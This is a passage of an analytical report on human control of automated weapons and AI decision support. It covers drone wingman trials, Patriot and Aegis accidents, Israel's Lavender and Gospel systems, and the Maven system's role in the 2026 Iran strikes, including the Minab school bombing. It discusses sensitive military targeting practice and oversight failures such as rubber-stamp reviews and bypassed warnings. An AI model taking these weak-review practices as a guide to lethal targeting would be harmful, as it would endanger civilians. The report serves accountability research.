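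The firing involved one drone and two crewed aircraft, so it did not test whether one person can manage several armed machines. Boeing had come closer to testing that in June 2025, when one Wedgetail operator directed two MQ-28s in flight and a simulated third, without missiles. The December firing also did not test target identification, because everyone knew what the target was. It was still successful enough for the Australian government to announce about A$1.4 billion to turn the MQ-28 into an operational aircraft (Australian Department of Defence, *Funding boost for Australian-made Ghost Bat*, 2025).

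The US Air Force calls its uncrewed wingmen collaborative combat aircraft. Two candidates are General Atomics' YFQ-42A and Anduril's YFQ-44A. In October 2025 an F-22 pilot used a tablet in the cockpit to direct an MQ-20, an older General Atomics drone standing in for them. This involved one pilot, one drone and no weapons. In the Valiant Shield exercise of 2026, F-35 pilots at Misawa Air Base in Japan trained with computer-generated wingmen. The U.S. Pacific Command's *Measuring the Mind of the Warfighter* (2026) describes this as the first use of virtual collaborative combat aircraft in a live exercise. It calls the wingmen semi-autonomous, but does not report how many each pilot had or who authorised their simulated weapons.

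Swarm trials have much higher ratios of machines to operators. In November 2021 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held the final exercise of its OFFSET swarm programme at Fort Campbell, an American army base. Raytheon, one of the contractors, reported that a single operator controlled 130 real drones and 30 simulated ones. The swarm had to search a mock town, and the drones had no live weapons. Julie Adams, a roboticist at Oregon State University, measured commanders' workload in the programme and found that it often exceeded the overload threshold, but only for a few minutes at a time.

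| Trial | What the machines did | Who authorised a weapon | Machines per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| MQ-28 missile firing, 2025 | Flew and launched the missile | The operator in the Wedgetail | One |
| F-22 with MQ-20, 2025 | Flew as the pilot directed | No weapon | One |
| Valiant Shield, 2026 | Flew as simulated wingmen | Not reported | Not reported |
| DARPA swarm, 2021 | Searched a mock town | No live weapon | 160, of which 30 simulated |

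These ratios depend on how much the operator has to do. An operator can send 160 drones to search a town with a few orders. If each drone then found one possible target and the operator spent 30 seconds on each, the review would take 80 minutes, longer than many small drones can stay in the air. One person could therefore command an armed swarm of that size only if the drones found few targets, other people shared the review, or the drones attacked under a rule chosen in advance. In the British tests of 2016, operators reached a similar limit with only four or five systems.

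### Refusing and stopping

Speed is the easiest result to measure, and DASH has also measured the number and validity of plans. Researchers recorded workload in the second trial too, but the official account gives no figures. During the Valiant Shield exercise, researchers in Guam fitted battle managers with wristbands that recorded skin conductivity and heart-rate variability, which software used to estimate how hard each person was working. Estimated workload rose sharply when people talked, listened and moved items on a screen at the same time. A commander could use such data to see when a reviewer has too much to do. Low workload is harder to interpret, because a reviewer who approves everything without reading it could look just as relaxed as one whose software is working well.

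The published DASH results don't include how often crews accepted a bad recommendation or rejected a good one. The MASH trial came closest, because the crews also served as "expert evaluators" who looked for flaws in the software's reasoning. But people asked to find flaws, with the programmers sitting behind them, are likely to be more critical than a tired crew at war. In November 2025, an Air Force trial called Capstone tested several tools nearer to everyday use, including the Maven Smart System, on targets that appeared at short notice. DefenseScoop's *Latest Air Force capstone tests AI, joint integration for battle management* (2025) describes progress in sharing data between services but also gives no error rates.

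The Air Force runs DASH to work out what software to buy, not to certify that software as safe. Lieutenant Colonel Wesley Schultz, one of the organisers, told DefenseScoop that his unit goes into an experiment expecting to learn, not to pass it like a test. Whether people catch errors is still one of the more useful things the unit could learn, since Claude's answer to the errors in the second trial was to keep a human in the loop.

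Organisers could measure this by planting wrong recommendations, as the West Point researchers did with aircraft. They would need to plant many, because a crew that approves one wrong attack in ten would catch all the wrong attacks 35% of the time in a test with ten of them, but only about 0.5% of the time in a test with 50. Wrong recommendations should also be rare, because reviewers may relax after a long run of good advice. If 5% of recommendations were wrong, a test with 50 wrong ones would need 1,000 in all. At 30 seconds each, reviewing them would take more than eight hours, compared with 45 minutes for the simulations in the second DASH trial. A two-week event has room for a test of this length, but it would leave less time for improving the software.

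For an armed drone, the equivalent test would let the operator authorise an attack and then reveal that the target is friendly. Organisers could record how long the operator takes to notice and order a stop, and how long the drone takes to respond, with a good radio link and with a jammed one. If the operator needs eight seconds and the weapon arrives in six, the operator cannot stop the attack despite having the authority to do so.

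## Accident investigations of automated air defence

Since the 1980s, air defence crews have supervised weapons that can select a target and fire at it. When these weapons killed the wrong people, investigators could work from recorded data, wreckage and witnesses, so the record is unusually detailed. The best-documented American cases involve Patriot, an Army missile system, and Aegis, which links the radars, computers and missiles on Navy ships.

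Patriot needs an operator's authorisation to fire in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, in more crowded airspace. The Army at first told crews not to use automatic mode, but gained confidence in it after crews used it against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991. It then cut their training and staffed the crews with less experienced people. Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, warned against this course in 1992. Hawley therefore has a stake in the argument, but the official investigations support much of it.

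### The Tornado

Early on 23 March 2003, local time, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot crew was watching for ballistic missiles. Their display showed the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile (a weapon that homes in on radars) coming straight at them. They queried its friend-or-foe signal and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing both airmen. The British inquiry, summarised in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), found that the crew had followed their rules for self-defence.

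The crew had few ways to check whether the aircraft was friendly. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach their battalion only by radio through a neighbouring battery. They could query the encrypted friendly signal, but not the unencrypted one that all coalition aircraft used, because the battery did not have the codes for it loaded. The Tornado's transponder also had a fault, probably a power failure, that the airmen did not know about. The inquiry concluded that the missing codes made the accident more likely, though having them might not have helped if the transponder had lost all power.

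Patriot's software labelled the Tornado an anti-radiation missile because its criteria covered such missiles from all over the world, not just the ones Iraq might have, and were broad enough to include a descending Tornado. If the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed. But their training had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had not focused on false alarms. Waiting would also have been risky, since a real anti-radiation missile could have killed them.

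The inquiry calls the battery "autonomous" because it was cut off from headquarters, not because the machine decided to fire. It describes the crew making a decision and launching a missile, which suggests that the battery was in semi-automatic mode, with a human in the loop. A wingman told to fire at any aircraft without a friendly signal could have made the same mistake.

### The F/A-18

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted an additional check before Patriot fired, so they had units put their launchers on standby. The computers could stay in automatic mode but could not fire until somebody returned a launcher to "ready". On 2 April the system displayed a false ballistic missile track, which investigators later attributed to radar interference. The tactical director, the officer in charge at battalion level, ordered the launchers to "ready".

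According to Hawley, the director meant the order only to prepare the batteries. But the subordinate batteries were in automatic mode, so it had the same effect as an order to fire. The interceptor's own seeker found no ballistic missile and locked on to a nearby US Navy F/A-18, whose pilot died.

Commanders had added the standby step to give people more control, but it failed within two weeks. The director had authority over the launchers but did not know, or had forgotten, what the system would do once they were ready. A person made a decision before the launch, as the rules intended, but did not decide to attack anything.

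An Army board recommended a reprimand for the director because it judged that there had been enough evidence to abort the missile after launch. Hawley calls this hindsight. The reprimand would certainly have put most of the blame on one person for an error that the organisation had made likely, although it was fair to expect the director to know which mode the batteries were in.

### Eleven engagements and 41,000 flights

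The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, reviewed Patriot's performance in the war. Its full report is classified, but the public summary identifies three shortfalls. The encrypted friend-or-foe system performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises. Patriot, surveillance aircraft and Aegis ships lacked a common picture of the airspace. Patriot's displays, software and operating rules were poorly suited to the war, because they relied on largely automatic operation and "operators were trained to trust the system's software".

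The board still judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. Crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, with eight successes and one probable success. Including the two allied aircraft, Patriot made 11 engagements, 18% of them against friendly forces. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so Patriot shot down one aircraft for roughly every 20,500 sorties. The same performance produces such different rates because real targets were rare, as with the covered trucks. Friendly flights outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one.

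Automatic mode makes more sense against a mass missile attack than it did in Iraq, where missile attacks were rare and many friendly aircraft were flying. The board recommended giving operators more involvement and control, which would require new software, displays and training.

### The Vincennes

On 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from an airport that military aircraft also used. A year earlier, Iraqi missiles had killed 37 sailors on another American ship, and the Navy had since given captains more freedom to fire. The airliner appeared on radar at 10:47. Four minutes later, Captain Will Rogers decided to fire, and two missiles killed all 290 people on board.

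The airliner was climbing slowly in a civilian air corridor. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes' Crew* reported that the Vincennes' crew had Aegis data showing this but concluded that the aircraft was descending at the speed of a fighter. A nearby frigate, USS Sides, had the same radar data through a link between the ships. Its captain held fire because the aircraft was not behaving like a fighter.

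In this case people misread correct data, so removing the machine would not have prevented the error. The gunboats, the fear of attack and the unanswered radio warnings would have remained. Letting the machine decide might not have helped either. A computer that checked altitude would have detected the climb, but one that simply fired at any approaching aircraft that did not answer warnings would have killed the same people.

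Aegis recorded the airliner's altitude correctly, but its design may still have contributed by making it easy for a frightened crew to look at the wrong aircraft. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) describes how the system automatically changed the airliner's track number and gave the old one to a US Navy aircraft landing on a carrier. Anyone who looked up the old number would therefore have found an aircraft that really was descending. Rogers did not know about the change, and a senior officer who could have checked the altitude did not do so.

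The Pentagon cleared the crew in the Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988). A memorandum in the report approved the findings, as modified by senior officers, and called for the withdrawal of an administrative censure. The captain had full authority and plainly made the decision to fire, but he was not punished for the deaths.

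### Two services, similar machines

Crews can fail by trusting a machine or by misreading one, so how an armed force trains them to use it matters. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, compared how the Army ran Patriot with how the Navy ran Aegis. Both systems can identify and attack targets automatically or leave these tasks to people.

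| | Army, Patriot | Navy, Aegis |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred way of working | Automatic engagement by default, in guidance from 2002 | Decisions by the crew |
| Identifying an aircraft | Operators tended to accept the software's label | Several sailors work on it, even in an automatic mode |
| Training | Critics said it relied on rote drills | A 1991 manual warned that friend-or-foe equipment could fail |
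| Fatal error | Accepting false labels or tracks | Misreading correct data |

The comparison gives good reason to think that training and doctrine affect how much control people have over the same kind of machine. It does not show which service's approach is safer, because the incidents were 15 years apart, in different wars, and Kahn and colleagues do not report how often each system tracked a friendly or civilian aircraft without harming it. They also write that Aegis identified Flight 655 as civilian, but the Pentagon's investigation, as cited by Bode and Watts, found that Aegis could not determine aircraft types and left that to human judgement.

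The Navy manual tells crews to get more units to look at an aircraft that does not answer the friend-or-foe query, but if time is short, they "must assume that the contact is an enemy". A sailor could doubt the equipment, as the manual advises, and still shoot at a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder. Doubting the equipment protects people only if the crew is allowed to hold fire while in doubt.

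### What changed afterwards

After the second Patriot shootdown, the US Air Force, which had operational control of the batteries, took away their authority to fire even in self-defence. Crews needed specific permission for each engagement. Patriot launched no more missiles in that war, but Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles at the areas it defended, so the new rule was hardly tested. Hawley doubted that crews could get permission in time to stop a real ballistic missile.

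The Army added oversight of engagement decisions and accepted that the system could be wrong. Instructors taught crews to question the computer's labels and introduced scenarios like those of 2003. But Hawley reported in 2017 that courses were not much longer and that operators still left the job before they were truly proficient. In tests of new software, crews still made similar mistakes, especially when events departed from the script, though better training may have made some mistakes less common.

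The British inquiry's reviewer recommended checking each aircraft's friend-or-foe signal after take-off and making the Tornado's cockpit warning cover every kind of failure. These modest measures don't depend on a tired operator noticing a problem in the last minute. The US Navy spent seven years researching the Vincennes disaster and redesigned parts of the Aegis display to remove obvious sources of error.

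Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that the conditions for good oversight are largely fixed once a weapon is in service. The Patriot case partly supports this. Patriot's automatic mode gave operators few points at which to influence an attack, and more training could not add any. But during a short war, commanders changed who could authorise a launch, so an armed force can still alter some important conditions after buying a weapon, though it may have only crude ways to do so, such as the standby switch.

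### When nominal supervision becomes normal

Bode first argued that air defence practice has quietly lowered the standard of human control in the 2021 report with Watts, which drew on these accidents and a catalogue of 28 systems. In automatic mode, many of the short-range systems can detect and engage a target in about six seconds. Bode and Watts warn that the lower standard weakens efforts to write meaningful human control into law.

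Since 1987, US law has required an "affirmative human decision" before a ballistic missile defence system uses lethal fire, but it does not define the phrase. In Hawley's experience, officials considered little more than "having a warm body at the system's control station" enough to meet the requirement for human control. The Pentagon also relies on a human supervisor when it exempts supervised defensive weapons from senior review, though that supervisor may have only seconds to act.

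Bode and Watts have stronger evidence about what the machines can do than about what states consider acceptable. Their catalogue relies on public sources, including manufacturers' marketing, and a system with an automatic mode may usually run in another mode. Governments also treated the shootdowns as failures and changed their procedures. Bode and Watts reply, fairly, that these changes were tactical and that no government questioned whether adding more automation was wise.

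They would require operators to understand how the system chooses targets and where it is weak, to understand the situation around them, and to be able to question the machine's output. The second requirement is also relevant to the other airliner disasters they examined. In 2014 a Buk missile launcher, apparently operating alone in eastern Ukraine, shot down Malaysia Airlines Flight 17, killing 298 people. In 2020 an Iranian crew shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 with a Tor missile system, killing 176 people. According to an Iranian commander, the crew mistook the plane for a cruise missile. The operator had about ten seconds to decide and could not reach headquarters. As with the Tornado, a link to someone who knew which aircraft were friendly or civilian could have helped more than a better view of the same radar symbol.

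### The errors that crews caught

These cases are few, and investigators chose them because people died. Nobody published a count of the errors that supervisors caught. A reporter with the Patriot batteries in 2003, whom Bode and Watts quote, described displays that showed nonexistent missiles and labelled friendly American aircraft as incoming missiles. Crews evidently did not fire at every false target. But the accident reports can't be used to tell whether they fired on, for example, two of 100 false targets, and so stopped 98% of the errors, or two of four, and stopped only half.

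The software was also older and easier to examine than much of today's military AI. British investigators could determine that Patriot's criteria for classifying a target as an anti-radiation missile were too broad. An image-recognition model trained on thousands of pictures may have no written criteria to inspect. Investigators would need the original sensor data, the exact model version and a record of what the operator saw, and the armed force would have to start saving all of this before an accident happened.

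## Decision support in the wars in Gaza and Iran

In Gaza since October 2023, and in Iran since February 2026, software has helped to find and rank targets while people approved the strikes, as in version A of the truck example. Patriot and Aegis, by contrast, could fire without a person choosing the target. The evidence on these wars is weaker than the record on air defence, because no public investigation shows what reviewers saw on their screens and many of the most important claims come from anonymous sources.

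### From data to an approved target

The systems in both wars work in roughly the same way. They first fuse data, which means collecting records from many sources and linking them to one person or place. An intercepted call, a drone image and an old intelligence report may all concern the same building, but the software or an analyst has to match them, and a mistake in matching can attach a militant's phone history to a shopkeeper.

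The software then nominates targets by comparing the fused records with a pattern or by taking entries from an existing database. It ranks these targets for a person to approve or reject.

An error in an early record can survive all these steps unless somebody looks at fresh evidence. Suppose three reviewers each catch 80% of errors. Together they will miss fewer than one error in 100 if they use separate evidence, but if they all consult the same outdated record, they may catch no more errors than one reviewer would alone.

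### Lavender and Gospel

Israel's two best-known targeting systems are Gospel, which recommends buildings and other structures, and Lavender, which marks people. The main public account of the Lavender system is *Lavender*, an investigation that the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham published in +972 Magazine and Local Call in April 2024. Abraham interviewed six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war in Gaza and worked with AI-generated targets.

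According to these officers, Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Its developers trained it on known militants to find other people with similar characteristics. Abraham also drew on *The Human-Machine Team*, a 2021 book by the then commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency. The book's examples of suspicious characteristics include sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant and changing phones every few months. The commander regarded people as the bottleneck in producing targets.

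A person had to set the score that made someone a target, and lowering that threshold lengthened the list. Early in the war, Lavender marked as many as 37,000 people. Intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred and judged about 90% to be correctly identified. About two weeks into the war, the officers said, the army allowed units to use the lists without examining why Lavender had marked someone or looking at the underlying intelligence.

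One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target, mostly to confirm that the person was a man, since the armed groups had no women in their ranks. The officer claimed to have had "zero added-value as a human". This check would identify women whom Lavender had marked by mistake, but not policemen or men who had been given a militant's old phone, both of which the officers mentioned as sources of error.

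The 10% error rate describes people whom Lavender had already marked, so it is the figure a reviewer most needs. If it held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people had little or no connection to an armed group. One officer said that the training data was based on a loose definition of "Hamas operative" and included civil defence workers. The real figure could be higher if the people who checked the sample used the same definition, because they would have counted some mistakes as correct.

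Longer checks would have taken a lot of work, but not an impossible amount for an army at war. At 20 seconds each, one officer could review 37,000 names in about 206 hours. At ten minutes each, the same list would take about 6,200 hours, or 26 officers working eight hours a day for a month. If the officers' account is accurate, the short reviews were the army's choice rather than a requirement of the technology.

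Another system, called "Where's Daddy?", alerted the army when a marked person entered the family home, but some officers told Abraham that bombs had hit houses after the target had left. They also said that in the early weeks the army had accepted the deaths of 15 or 20 civilians in an attack on a junior militant. If Lavender marked someone by mistake, a strike could therefore kill that person's family as well.

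### Israel's denial and the later evidence

In a statement to the Guardian that April, the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) denied using AI to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people its forces could attack. The IDF said its procedures require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that it meets the definitions in international law and in Israel's own orders. It also denied having a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

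The dispute is partly about whether Lavender is a database that brings records together or a program that scores people. It is also about what officers did with the output, and here both accounts could be partly true. An army can have a written rule that every target must be independently examined, while a unit under pressure treats a 20-second look as enough to satisfy it.

The IDF has been more open about Gospel. In November 2023, it described on its website a system that extracts intelligence automatically and makes recommendations, with the goal of a complete match between the machine's recommendation and a person's identification. A complete match would be reassuring only if the person had worked independently, because a person who copied every recommendation would also produce one. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the IDF, told the Israeli news site Ynet in 2023 that analysts used to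 produce 50 targets a year in Gaza and that a machine now produced 100 in a day.

Later reporting has made some of the claims about Lavender more credible. A week after Abraham's article, the Guardian described a recorded talk from early 2023 by an Israeli colonel, the head of data science and AI at Unit 8200. The colonel explained how the unit used machine learning to find other members of an armed group from a list of known ones, and said it had used the method during the fighting of May 2021. The talk is hard to reconcile with a flat denial that Israel uses AI to identify militants, but it did not describe how officers reviewed the results in the later war.

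In December 2024 the New York Times reported on an order from 7 October 2023 that let mid-ranking officers endanger up to 20 civilians in a strike. The newspaper had reviewed dozens of military records and interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials. The IDF acknowledged changing its rules after that day's Hamas attack but said it had followed the law. The claim about 20 civilians therefore no longer depends only on the six officers Abraham cited, although the claim about the 20-second check mostly still does.

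In February 2025, the Associated Press reported a rare example of an officer catching an error. The Israeli intelligence officer told its reporters that a system had tagged about 1,000 people as possible militants because their names appeared in a spreadsheet called "finals", which was a list of students taking school exams. The officer noticed the error by checking the evidence behind the tags, which the officers who spoke to Abraham said they did not have to do. The example is consistent with *Black Box Warfare*, the experiment in which Israeli personnel were fairly sceptical of a machine's recommendations. Practice may have varied a great deal between units.

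### Maven in Iran

The American campaign against Iran, Operation Epic Fury, began on 28 February 2026. No one disputes that its planners used AI. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded it, said in a video briefing that AI tools helped staff sift large amounts of data in seconds. The Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, explained the Maven Smart System at a Palantir conference in March.

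*AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) summarises Stanley's account of how Maven combined radar signals, satellite and drone images, intercepted communications and other data in one picture of the battlefield. Maven identified the American unit best placed to strike a target and generated courses of action, including the direction of attack and the munitions. Commanders had previously consulted eight or nine separate systems. With Maven, they could go from identifying a target to ordering a strike by clicking on a screen.

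Palantir's platform has also included Anthropic's Claude since late 2024. According to Klare, commanders could ask the combined system for lists of radar stations, missile batteries or senior commanders, ranked by strategic importance. After a strike, it could review the damage reports and produce a new list within minutes. Olson (2026), in *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?*, cites a Wall Street Journal report that Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, used Claude for "intelligence assessments, target identification and simulating battle scenarios". Central Command continued to use Claude after President Trump told agencies to stop because of the dispute over Anthropic's contract.

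Claude's role may have been more modest than "target identification" suggests. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, says Claude scanned and summarised documents inside Maven. According to people familiar with the campaign, the military mostly used AI to find unknown or moving targets, and much less for fixed sites already on its lists. These accounts are compatible, since a summary of intelligence reports can help an officer identify a target. But they make it hard to say how many of the sites that American forces struck were first identified by software.

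### One target every 86 seconds

Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026) reported that American forces hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, an average of about one every 86 seconds. Critics of the campaign could easily conclude that nobody had time to consider any of the targets.

That doesn't follow, because a headquarters can review many targets at once. Twenty teams working in parallel around the clock would each have had about 29 minutes per target, and 42 teams would each have had an hour. These team counts are hypothetical, and the Pentagon has not published the real number.

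The teams could also have started before the first day. Most targets at the start of a planned campaign are deliberate, meaning that staff choose and examine them beforehand. Albergotti reports that Central Command had compiled its list of Iranian targets over decades, under the scrutiny of military lawyers, and that reviewers would normally look at each target again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. A site could have had hours of attention before it was struck, or it could have been on the list for years without a proper review.

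The pace later fell. Klare cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, or about one every four minutes. At that rate, the same 20 teams would have had 84 minutes per target. But a larger share of the later targets had probably appeared during the war, so staff would have been able to do less of the work in advance. The average time per target may therefore have risen while the time between finding a target and striking it fell.

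Some reports confuse suggesting targets with striking them. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* states that Claude and Maven suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, but Cooper's figure was for targets that American forces had hit. People would have rejected none of Maven's suggestions if it had suggested only the 1,000 targets that were hit, and two-thirds if it had suggested 3,000. The number of rejections is not public, so the pace of the strikes shows little about how well people reviewed the suggestions.

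A larger campaign is more likely to include rare errors. Even if 99.9% of the 13,000 targets had been correct, 13 would have been wrong.

### The school in Minab

American missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a city in southern Iran, on the first morning of the war, while children were in class. The navy of Iran's Revolutionary Guards was using other buildings on the same block, and those buildings were a lawful target, according to Just Security.

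The mistake began at least a decade earlier. *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (The New Arab, 2026) describes satellite images from 2013 that show the school and the base in one compound. Images from 2016 show a fence between them and a separate entrance to the school, but the American target database still listed the school as part of the military site.

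In 2019 an analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in a digital intelligence tool. According to The Decoder, citing a Los Angeles Times report, the tool was not linked to the official database the military uses to develop targets. The note never reached commanders. Staff reviewed the building several times afterwards, but nobody corrected the entry.

The database, called MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual input. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule, and the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, pointed out long-standing deficiencies in 2020. During the fighting in Syria in the mid-2010s, some target data was 10 or 20 years old. Officials therefore had good reason to expect some of the Iranian entries to be wrong, even if they did not know which ones.

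According to the New York Times, planners used imagery that was seven years old. If that figure and the date of the fence are both right, the imagery was from about 2019 and should already have shown the fence. Its age would then be only part of the explanation, because somebody would also have failed to notice what it showed, or to ask why a naval facility had a separate entrance from the street.

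In July CNN reported that the target-development platform had contained repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence. Three unnamed sources said that senior officers had bypassed these warnings for "expediency" and that this had led directly to the strike. The New Arab, which relayed their account, adds that analysts had been unable to update all the information before the campaign began. The military may therefore have gone ahead knowing that it had more doubtful entries than it could check.

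It is also unclear whether anyone carried out target vetting, in which intelligence staff check the accuracy of the information behind a target. Vetting is optional in American doctrine. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip it on the first day of a new campaign. Central Command did review its targets before the war, but that review was not necessarily vetting.

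Early accounts differ on what planners thought the building was. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), one person told the Washington Post that it was an approved target that the military had identified as a factory. Another knew of an arms depot in the area but could not tell whether the missile had missed the depot or officials had mistaken the school for it. Later accounts mostly describe an outdated entry for a naval base. These differences matter because a missile that misses its target calls for a different remedy than one aimed at the wrong building.

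A United Nations fact-finding mission on Iran concluded in September that American forces had aimed the missile at the school building, though not that they knew it was full of children (Anzalone, 2026). *UN Report* quotes the mission's finding that the United States acted "with the requisite mental element of recklessness". The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, because it judged the Americans' failure to recognise the school to be "beyond mere negligence". The State Department disputed the credibility of the mission's report.

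The military could fairly easily have met its legal duty to verify the target. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) treats the use of outdated intelligence as a failure to take all feasible precautions. The fence was visible from space, and Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings. The strike was also planned and aimed at a fixed building, so the military could not argue that it had only seconds to decide.

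### Whether AI was to blame

The New York Times reported the preliminary findings of the military's investigation on 11 March. The officials it interviewed thought new technology was unlikely to have caused the mistake and blamed a common but sometimes devastating "human error in wartime" (The New York Times, 2026, archived text). A week later, Albergotti's mostly unnamed sources also blamed the people who gather intelligence and maintain target lists. Albergotti goes further, arguing that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake because it could have compared old and new images or found the school on the internet.

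AI has a larger role in other accounts. Klare writes that a preliminary Central Command assessment found the school had been on an AI-generated target list "without adequate human supervision", but also calls AI's role unclear. Bloomberg then reported on 15 October that the unpublished investigation blamed flawed intelligence, out-of-date imagery and an overreliance on AI, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026). Crust News is openly hostile to the defence secretary, but it attributes the findings to Bloomberg and does not claim to have seen the investigation.

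The officers who blamed human error and the investigators who reportedly criticised the use of AI may both be right about different stages of the same failure. People left the wrong entry in the database long before Maven used it. Maven may then have put the site on a ranked list with a suggested weapon, and officers may have assumed from its place on the list that somebody had checked it. That would be overreliance on AI even though the software had not misidentified anything.

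If the warnings in CNN's account were part of the software, people overrode correct advice from it. The reported reason was haste, not distrust of the machine, so this was not clearly algorithm aversion. It was not automation bias either, at least at that point. A force can rely too much on software's list of targets and still give too little weight to the same software's warnings about that list.

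Albergotti's comparison is fair but incomplete. An automated check against public maps could have flagged the school for a person to look at, and some targeting experts told the Los Angeles Times that they wanted this kind of check. But the military apparently already had a note, a newer image and a warning, and an automated check is useful only if somebody runs it and has time to deal with the result.

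Investigators could settle much of the dispute by checking Maven's logs for whether the site was on the list before Maven ranked it, what the screen showed about the age of the data, and who dismissed the warning. More than 120 House Democrats asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth similar questions in March. According to Common Dreams' *Question for Hegseth*, they asked what role AI had played in selecting targets, assessing intelligence and making legal determinations.

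The table shows how strong the evidence is for the main claims about the strike.

| Claim | Main evidence |
|---|---|
| American planners used AI in the campaign | Named officials, on the record |
| A Tomahawk cruise missile struck the base beside the school | Video that the New York Times verified |
| A fence separated the school from the base by 2016 | Satellite images |
| The United States hit the school | Preliminary military findings, reported through unnamed officials, and the UN mission |
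| The target database was out of date | Unnamed officials, in several news reports |
| An analyst had noted the change in 2019 | A Los Angeles Times report on the inquiry |
| Officers bypassed warnings about old data | Three unnamed sources who spoke to CNN |
| Overreliance on AI contributed | Bloomberg's account of an unpublished report |

The evidence is stronger for what happened on the ground than for what happened inside the headquarters, where any loss of human control would have taken place.

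### The dead and the unfinished inquiry

Published death tolls range from about 150 to 182. Iranian state media reported around 150 deaths by the next day and soon raised the figure to 168, according to AP text in the Iron Mountain Daily News (2026). In March, *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (Bowman, Lonsdorf and Brumfiel, 2026) gave a toll of at least 165, while The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026) gave at least 175.

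The highest figure, 168 children and 14 adults, comes from CNN, which cited Iranian state media. The Jerusalem Post, citing the BBC, reported a total of 168, including around 110 children. Someone may have mistaken the total for the number of children and then added adults who were already counted.

The lowest recent figure, 156, is also the most detailed. Crust News calls it the Minab prosecutor's final count and lists 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a clinic technician and an unborn child. *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes* (YAC News, 2026) reports that the UN mission used "at least 156". This figure is probably the best estimate, though it comes from an official of a government at war with the United States. No list of names was public yet when AP reconstructed the strike in July.

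The American inquiry began quickly. In March Hegseth announced that a general from outside Central Command would lead it, which was meant to make investigators more independent. A Reuters report carried by Al-Monitor (2026) notes that such investigations can lead to disciplinary action. The general's findings reached Central Command in April, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. On 19 May Cooper told Congress that the investigation was "coming to an end".

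The matter remained unresolved that summer. Bloomberg's *Senators Seek to Pressure Hegseth on Iran Girls’ School Strike* (2026) reported that in June senators added a clause to their draft defence bill that would restrict three-quarters of Hegseth's travel budget until the Pentagon handed over details of the strike. In July an official told CNN that the delay was due to mistakes that went back years and needed further examination.

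CNN also reported that the military had not ordered the full intelligence review that normally follows a notable strike. One unnamed source said the review could not take place alongside the independent investigation. Another linked the delay to 2025, when the head of an intelligence agency lost his job after the agency's assessment contradicted Trump's claim that American bombs had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear capabilities.

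In September, Press TV's *Pentagon probe finds ‘cascade of preventable failures’ behind US strike* (2026) attributed the quoted phrase in its title to the Pentagon's inquiry and cited officials involved in it. Press TV belongs to the Iranian state, so its account needs support from other sources, and it has some. Its claim that American officials knew within hours that their own forces were responsible resembles AP's finding, in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026), that the military had evidence almost immediately. The description of the failures as preventable also fits earlier CNN and Los Angeles Times reporting on the warnings and the analyst's note.

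Bloomberg's October article is the better source for what the investigation concluded. It said that the investigation's report had been nearly finished for months and that Hegseth's advisers had told staff not to release it before the midterm elections on 3 November. A week before the article, members of Congress complained in a letter (Office of Rep. Crow, 2026) that the Pentagon had neither acknowledged responsibility nor released its findings. Trump first blamed Iran for the strike, but by June he was saying, "Nobody did that on purpose."

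### The five conditions in two wars

Militaries used decision-support collaboration in both wars, and a person had the formal authority to refuse each strike. The table compares reported practice with the five conditions of control. The Gaza entries describe Lavender and depend heavily on Abraham's sources, whose account the IDF disputes.

| Condition | Gaza | Iran, in the Minab case |
|---|---|---|
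| Information | Reviewers did not have to see the evidence behind a name | The entry was wrong, but better information existed |
| Time | As little as 20 seconds | Unknown, but planners had prepared the target in advance |
| Power to refuse or stop | Officers could reject a name | Officers could reject or re-verify a target |
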